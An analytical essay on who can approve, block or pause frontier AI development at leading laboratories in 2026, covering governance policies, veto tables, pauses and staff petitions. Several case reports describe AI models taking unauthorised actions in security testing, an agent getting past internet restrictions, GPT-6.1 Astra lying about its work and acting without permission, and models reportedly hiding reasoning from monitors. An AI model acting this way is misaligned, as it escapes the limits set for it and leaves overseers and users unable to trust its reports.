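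The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the change as a refusal to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good. That is a little too blunt, because Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes and made this clearer in April, although being free to pause does not oblige it to. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action without real commitments. He argues that everything depends on trust because Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time.

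His criticism is largely right about formal authority, but it applies to the earlier versions too. The board could always amend the policy, and the chief executive and the officer already had the final say in 2024. The old pledge did make it embarrassing to continue without safeguards. The rewrite kept the same two people in charge but gave them more discretion.

Anthropic has since used that discretion. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy just before its listing. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

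### Approving, blocking and dismissing

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this decision to their chief executives, although Anthropic's shares it with an officer.

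| Decision | Who approves | Who can block | Who can dismiss the approver | Has anyone used the block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, development and deployment in the ordinary case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody else has a veto in the policy | The board, most of whose members the trust appoints | Amodei paused general release himself; no known block by the board or trust |
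| Anthropic, when the case depends largely on competitors' risks | The same two, plus the board and the trust | The board or the trust | The same board | No known refusal |
| OpenAI, release | Chief executive or a designated alternative | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The commercial board, whose members the foundation appoints | No confirmed halt by the committee |

Dismissing the chief executive is a slow and clumsy way to stop a model. A board that objects to one release may not want to lose him over it, and he may know that. Dismissal may also fail, as it did when OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and he was back four days later.

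Directors may have privately persuaded Amodei or Altman to change plans, so the lack of known cases where the board or the committee blocked a decision doesn't prove that they are powerless.

### The "Who Can Say No?" test

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter way to read company documents. By its standard, someone has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while that still makes a difference, and must answer for failing to do so. Being able to warn, audit or publish is not enough. The paper's model is a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown.

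They ask every laboratory who inside it can say no, who outside can check the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. To count as an answer, a reply must contain four things:

1. A named person who owns the decision. A committee or job title is not enough.
2. The date on which the arrangement began or will begin.
3. A number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.
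4. A stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation. An honest statement that neither has happened also counts.

Anthropic's policy gets a mixed result. It is dated and assigns decisions to job titles rather than names, though the chief executive's identity is public. It gives some numbers, such as the minimum of 200 employees who must see each unredacted Risk Report, but not the number of decisions that colleagues challenged or changed. Amodei used the power to pause in November, but he is one of the approvers, so this doesn't show that anyone could stop him.

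OpenAI does better on outside authority, because its committee can overrule the chief executive on a release and has a named chair and a dated legal basis. It is weaker on the last item as long as no use or test of the committee's power has been confirmed. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception if the foundation counts as outside, which is debatable because so many directors sit on both boards.

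The test is useful but can give misleading results. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company might stop many models because its supervisors are alert or because its earlier checks are poor. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative. A company could also satisfy all four requirements with a stop that applies only to unimportant decisions. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in laboratories adopting it.

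### Perhaps nobody can stop it

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that frontier AI has no single centre of control, which seems to contradict the claim of concentration. They argue that control over AI "is not taken; it is given away", one delegation at a time. The public depends on governments, which depend on laboratories, while boards depend on executives and users on developers. Companies can build AI systems, evaluators can examine them, and governments can make rules inside their own borders, but nothing connects these powers.

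They also argue that investment will keep the companies from slowing down, because so much money depends on fast progress. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to compute deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

In both accounts, a few executives decide what their own laboratories do, and outsiders have little say. The accounts differ on how much choice those executives have. If power is concentrated, persuading or replacing a handful of people should change what happens. But if Rosenbacke and colleagues are right, a new chief executive would face the same rivals and investors and would probably make the same decisions.

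The strong version of their argument is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pause. He announced it eleven days after Anthropic's listing, when investors' expectations were presumably high, so he evidently had some room to choose. But he paused general release, which is easier to give up for a while than training or internal use, and only at his own company.

Stopping the whole field is much harder. If five laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a joint pause, all five would agree only 33% of the time. In reality, each laboratory is more likely to agree if the others do. A good agreement could also raise the odds considerably, but none of the company documents creates one.

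The documents therefore partly support both accounts. At Anthropic, two people can approve a model in the ordinary case, but nobody at any laboratory has the right to stop the other laboratories. This dispersal of power gives little protection against a reckless decision by one company, because the people who might object hold power at other companies.

### Outside checks that the laboratories arranged

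In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. Anthropic had already arranged for external reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports in certain cases. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared standards body.

| Outside check | What it may see | May it stop anything? |
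|---|---|---|
| External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every section of the report, with only legally required redactions | No, but they may publish their criticism |
| Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI | What an employee can see | The companies have announced no such power |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not announced | Enforcement powers not announced |

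The external reviewers have some independence. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. But Anthropic is required to use them only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters to the risk, or when the trust asks for a review. They receive the report within a week of the board and trust receiving it, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer may have already approved the report.

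Embedded evaluators could see more, and sooner. Because they work alongside the staff, they might notice that a test is badly designed or that managers are ignoring a warning, even if neither appears in a finished report. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the arrangement lacks three things that make banking supervision work: the bank can't stop paying its supervisor, the supervisor has known steps for escalating a dispute, and the last step is an order the bank must obey.

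They instead propose a supervisor whom the laboratories would pay jointly through an independent body. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, including training above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a secure test environment. They say a contract would be enough at first, but a lasting system would need a law because a laboratory could withdraw from a contract just when a stop became expensive. Even legal powers don't guarantee that a supervisor will act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

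The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would cover several companies. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for how companies test models before release and report safety incidents, and for how outside auditors earn certification, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House has endorsed voluntary self-regulation and that Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company are working on their own versions.

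A shared body could help with the problem that no laboratory can solve alone, because a careful company would lose less by waiting if all members had to pass the same tests before release. That depends on what happens to a member that releases a model after failing a test. The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

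## Case reports: who decided to train, release, withhold or pause in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work in 2026, and in each case the order appears to have come from the company's leaders. There is no public account of a board, trust or safety committee forcing a pause or blocking a release. The cases are therefore good evidence that a chief executive can stop work at his own laboratory, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone inside could have overruled him if he had decided to continue.

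### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Long Live AI's *Anthropic built a model too risky to release* relays the company's explanation that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could exploit unknown flaws well enough to make a broad release dangerous.

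Anthropic made an early version of Mythos available to its own staff on 24 February, according to the model's system card, the document in which a laboratory describes a model's abilities and risks. This followed a review of the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people want from it. So the first big decision about Mythos was to allow internal use, about six weeks before Anthropic announced that the public would have to wait.

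Amodei later claimed that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches). The four months, from February to June, include the six weeks before the announcement, some of which any company would spend testing a new model. The announced restriction lasted closer to two months.

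The restriction was part of a larger change of priorities. Starting in early April, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quotes the company as saying that this work took precedence over everything else where necessary, even research. Anthropic thought Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company's internal use of AI agents had outgrown its methods of monitoring them. An instruction that overrides research across a whole company must come from near the top, although someone more junior may have proposed it.

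Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports OpenAI's view that Anthropic delayed the release because it lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and stood to gain if customers believed this. The transfer of engineers also fits Anthropic's explanation better, since a shortage of chips would not require more security staff. But both explanations could be true, and a laboratory that can't serve a model to everyone gives up less revenue by restricting it.

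### OpenAI stops, restarts and stops again

On 18 August, Altman announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company slowed down because Altman was concerned that the models might be improving faster than its ability to keep them safe. His concern had grown because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

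OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. During the two weeks, it strengthened the security of its research environments, expanded monitoring and had testers attack its systems to look for weaknesses.

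The large run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had chosen what evidence it needed, collected it, and judged whether it was good enough. The restart matters more than the pause for the question of who holds power over frontier AI, because a premature restart could harm people who had no part in the decision, while a needless pause mostly harms the company that orders it.

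Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, which made it the second leading laboratory to disclose such a step, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes. Its models had taken unauthorised actions during security testing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the details:

- Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own in-house tests of them.
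- For several weeks, it also stopped training unreleased models in the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier.
- By the time it announced all this, at the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed.

OpenAI paused again in late September, less than a month after its restart. After an agent got past the company's internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman later wrote that this had hurt the company's competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It is unclear when the company resumed all of that work.

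OpenAI's motives are also harder to judge because it was short of computing power. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was considering a slowdown. Astra's popularity was straining OpenAI's capacity at the time, and the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run can free chips for customers. No direct evidence shows that this motivated the September pause, but a company short of chips has a commercial reason to pause as well as a safety one, and it would rather discuss safety publicly.

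### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. It started with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its launch announcement. OpenAI had by then concluded that the model reached the Critical level for cyber ability. It therefore made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and let only a small group use the model's full abilities.

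In late September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

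This is the year's clearest case in which advice from staff evidently changed a major decision. The decision required less sacrifice than it might seem, because few customers want a model that lies about its work. Altman said on television that it was a normal decision, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also kept the underlying base model and hopes to train later versions of GPT-6 from it. The September pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company made two separate decisions to hold something back within about a week.

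Mythos was a harder test of restraint than GPT-6.1 Astra, because many customers would have paid for the same ability that made it dangerous, finding software flaws. Commercial and safety reasons supported the same decision on Astra, so we can't tell from that case which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

### Google and Meta

Far less is public about the decisions at Google and Meta. 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. That looks much like the staged release of Astra, but it isn't clear whose advice Google followed or whether the leaders of DeepMind and Alphabet agreed.

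Meta's case shows how easily outsiders can misjudge a company from its announcements. In August, PYMNTS covered OpenAI's slowdown under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so mentioning it also helped his argument. He controls Meta through his shares, so nobody at the company could easily have overruled his decision to delay the model, or a decision to release it.

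### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also said it had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and the general release of others. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei said the training delay was not caused by a security incident or a credible fear of one.

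Anthropic used the time to move well over a hundred people from training and inference (running finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, after already transferring dozens, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic plans to hold the releases until its systems for detecting misuse meet a higher standard.

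Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay. He argued in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI's figures broadly support him. At the current rate of progress, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points on Epoch's capabilities index, and since GPT-4 the typical leading model has kept first place for only about seven weeks. However, starting training six weeks late may not delay the finished model by six weeks, because Anthropic can use the extra time to improve its methods.

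Under a separate rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security and alignment can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The delay is intended to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. METR had just found some grounds for this concern. After seeing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

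A simple calculation shows how much such a rule can do. Suppose the laboratory keeps working with its previous model during the wait, and the new model would make research s times as fast. If the work on the next model takes longer than the wait, the rule delays it by:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days. If it makes research five times as fast, the delay is about 11 days. The rule therefore delays research more after a large jump in ability than after a small one, which is sensible, but never by more than the wait itself.

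Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If research speed doubled, that would delay the next model by 30 to 45 days, at least four times the delay under Anthropic's own rule. Global News attributes the difference to pressure on laboratories to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check either measure. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and that Anthropic will decide when its security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could help, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the laboratories, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access they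 promised.

The best evidence that the training delay is real comes from Anthropic's prospectus. According to Tech Trenches, the version filed on 26 October said that the company had decided to postpone pre-training a new model "for more than a month". Lying to investors in a prospectus is illegal, so even this sceptical writer believes that Anthropic postponed something. People who bought shares on 19 November could therefore have known about the delay before Amodei announced it 11 days later.

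### The same questions for every case

Companies usually announce decisions as "we", which hides who made them. OpenAI, for example, said "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Jain explained why GPT-6.1 Astra had failed and Altman defended the result, but the person who explains or defends a decision may not have made it. The table separates what the public knows from what it would need to know.

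| Decision | Who explained it | Whose advice is on record | Who could have blocked going ahead | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos (April) | The company, later Amodei | An alignment review preceded internal use | The board, by dismissing Amodei | Whether a shortage of chips contributed |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | Altman | Preliminary findings on Astra's cyber ability | The board, by dismissing Altman | Who first proposed the pause |
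| OpenAI restarts its largest run (28 August) | The company | None by name | The board, by dismissing Altman | Whether anyone objected |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages (September) | The company | Assessments under its Preparedness Framework | The foundation's safety committee | Whether the committee asked for changes |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September) | The company, later Altman and Brockman | None by name | The board, by dismissing Altman | When all the work resumed |
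| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Jain and Altman | Researchers who tested the model | The foundation's safety committee | Whether Altman first wanted to release it |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon (September) | The company | None by name | Alphabet's management and board | Almost everything about the discussion |
| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | Zuckerberg | None by name | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent | How long the delay was |
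| Anthropic delays training (announced November) | Amodei | None by name | The board, by dismissing Amodei | Whether the trust or board had a say |

The fourth column shows that these cases are a limited test of the vetoes described in company documents. Those vetoes can stop a model, but most of the well-reported decisions were already decisions to stop or delay one. OpenAI's safety committee had no reason to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra once management had cancelled it. Testing the committee's veto would require a case in which Altman wanted to release a model and the committee objected. The closest thing to such a conflict in 2026 was the government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5, which came from outside the company.

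OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 doesn't fill the gap. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, although people often remember the dismissal as a dispute about safety.

### Decisions that nobody announces

The list of cases probably makes the laboratories look more cautious than they were, because a pause is unusual and makes news, while a laboratory that continues training has nothing to announce.

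A hypothetical example shows how much public announcements can overstate a laboratory's restraint. Over a year, its leaders make 40 important decisions about training, internal use and release. They go ahead 36 times and hold back four times. They announce all four delays but only nine of the decisions to go ahead, because the other 27 concern training runs and internal tools that customers never see. Outsiders therefore know of 13 decisions, of which four, or 31%, show restraint, compared with 10% of all 40.

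Product releases are the exception, because companies advertise them. They show that the laboratories kept shipping in the same months they talked about slowing down. Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic use its lead to hold back its strongest models until about the end of the year, unless somebody caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released Astra six days after restarting.

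Most of the missing decisions are of other kinds. Outsiders know about the internal use of Mythos in February because Anthropic mentioned it in a system card. They know about the August restart because OpenAI had publicly said the run was on hold, which gave it a reason to report the change. Without that earlier announcement, the run might have resumed with no public notice. The least visible decision is an executive's rejection of a proposal to pause, since the company has no reason to publish it and the person who proposed the pause may be bound by confidentiality.

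Companies also gain from announcing restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He considers this an effective way to get competitors to copy good practices. A well-publicised delay can therefore also help a laboratory hire people, which offsets some of what it loses by delaying.

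Some decisions to hold back also go unreported. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own after most of the work had resumed. The public might never have heard of either pause if neither company had faced questions about its security incidents that summer. Other laboratories may have paused for a week or dropped a risky experiment without announcing it. But unreported decisions to hold back are probably less common than unreported decisions to continue, because laboratories continue by default.

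### Could they have chosen otherwise?

The cases fit two interpretations. A few executives may have stopped very expensive work because they thought stopping was right, without needing anyone's permission, or competition, incidents and public pressure may have left them few options.

The leaders often argue for the second reading. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly in September that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only so far because they feel they must stay ahead of China, and he considered the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Altman told his staff that he was open to a voluntary pause with competitors, though they might struggle to agree on one. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that on 30 November he and Brockman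 cited their own September pause as an example of how hard it is to be cautious without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in February for dropping its pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused alone, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

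OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own work in 2026, so a company can slow itself. "None of us can slow down alone" is true only in the sense that Rosenbacke and colleagues defend, which is that no company can slow the whole field by slowing itself. The leaders have an interest in blurring this with the false claim that they can't slow their own companies, since a chief executive who says he can't slow down sounds less responsible for what his company does next.

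The 2026 cases best support an intermediate claim, that a laboratory can slow down, but not for long without falling behind. The longest delay was Anthropic's four months with Mythos, when Amodei believed his company was several months ahead. The other delays of known length lasted from two to several weeks. None clearly exceeded the lead that the company thought it had. In the essay where he announced a delay to his next model, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

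Events clearly influenced the timing. OpenAI's August and September pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed security incidents. November's delay did not, by Amodei's account, but it came after months of warnings and resignations by researchers, and after the July statement in which more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked for help preparing a slowdown. As thezvi remarks of Anthropic, outsiders can't always tell whether a company chose to do the right thing or was forced to.

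Still, pressure alone doesn't explain the differences between companies. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run, while Anthropic paused only the riskier parts of its training. In November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while Anthropic's Amodei delayed a training run and restricted how the company could use its new models. Both companies faced the same competitors, similar investors and much the same public criticism, so their decisions should have been more alike if circumstances had fully determined them.

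Investors' reaction is harder to interpret. Eadicicco reports that Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly, yet the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced them. Shareholders may not have minded the delays, but some funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of his essay, because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day.

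On balance, the executives had real discretion over when to stop, what to stop and for how long, but competition left them a few months' leeway at most. Within that leeway, decisions differed enough between laboratories that it mattered who was in charge.

January will be a better test than any of the 2026 cases. Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety by then. Waiting would be fairly easy if Anthropic still shared the lead. If it waited after a competitor had moved clearly ahead, that would be strong evidence that a chief executive can put caution before the race even when his company is behind.

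## Testimony and petitions: how much staff and investors can change

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors got the board to reverse its firing of chief executive Sam Altman within four days. This is the best evidence that people with no vote can change what a leading laboratory does. But they were defending their leader, and staff who want their leaders to slow down have had less success, or success that is harder to trace to them.

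### The board dismisses Altman

Six people then sat on the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. In a statement that Stokel-Walker quotes, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

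Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return while the board looked for a replacement. On Sunday night it chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it.

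By late Tuesday the two sides had reached a deal for Altman to return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The directors kept their legal right to refuse the staff's demands. If they had refused, they would have controlled a company with hardly any employees, and Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, had just hired its leaders. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable because nobody who signed was risking unemployment.

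Staff had motives besides loyalty to Altman. The crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had also explained its decision so poorly that staff who might have shared its worries had little information to judge by. The board's formal authority failed in this case because nearly everyone whose work the company needed opposed the board. The same staff might not have united against Altman.

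### What the review and the trial added

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review that blamed a breakdown of trust rather than safety concerns. Directors who had joined after the revolt supervised the review. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over the company's move away from its non-profit origins, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis. Over a few days, a handful of people therefore considered combining two leading laboratories while their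 staff and investors knew little about it.

Sutskever's account is stronger evidence than a company's summary because he voted for the dismissal and could have faced prosecution for lying about it. But he was answering lawyers' questions two years later, in a case about something else, while running a competing laboratory.

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the company's restructuring. In May 2026, an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* points out that neither the jury nor the judge found that OpenAI had acted lawfully. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing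 Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that an antitrust question remained unresolved.

The trial exhibits included text messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed a possible joint bid for OpenAI. Musk already ran xAI and Zuckerberg controlled Meta, so a successful bid would have given the two men control of a third AI laboratory.

### A petition that the bosses signed

In July 2026, the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. It warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the petition gathered 1,134 signatures on its first day.

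The request in the employees' open letter is about preparation. As thezvi observes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come. This helps explain why so many did. Unlike the 2023 letter, it contained no deadline or threat.

The petition also didn't challenge the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

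Meta was the exception, because its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg published a post the same day arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was more dangerous.

OpenAI paused some training the following month, and Amodei called for slower development in September. It's hard to attribute either to the petition, which appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. That incident gave the leaders another reason to worry. Anthropic had also already said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause.

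The petition was addressed to the government, which at first did not do what the signers wanted. President Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The White House then agreed a voluntary accord with the companies in late September.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a more modest case for the petition, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Before July, a worried researcher might have thought she was unusual, but after the petition she could look up more than a thousand signatories, which would make any later joint action easier to organise.

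### Resignations and quieter victories

Employees can resign without anyone's permission, but doing so ends any influence they had inside the company. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a wave of departures and public warnings in February, including the departure of an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause later that month.

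In September, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that this time several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. Within days, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, in which he promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Coxon's protest may have hastened the promise, but the summer's security incidents and growing political hostility to AI were also pushing Amodei in that direction.

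The evidence that staff changed OpenAI's politics is stronger. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also went from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring this about. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

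OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company's positions ultimately depended on how fast its technology was advancing. Executives also had a commercial reason to change course, because they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Still, OpenAI moved from a position its researchers disliked to one they had argued for, and no comparable change can be shown for the July petition. But the victories concerned donations and legislation, and none of them stopped a model.

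On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the allegation was true, the dismissals show that management decides who keeps access to the company's secrets.

### Two dozen anonymous sources

The strongest reported demand from staff came in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely. Multiple employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

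Interviews like these can establish that a disagreement exists, especially when so many people describe it, but not how many employees hold each view. Two dozen sources are a tiny part of two large workforces, people with strong objections are more likely to talk to a reporter, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Readers also can't judge what an unnamed person saw first-hand or hoped to achieve by talking.

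The public record supports some of the account. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers found it deceptive. Outsiders can't test the advanced models, so it is harder to assess the most alarming claim, that these models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

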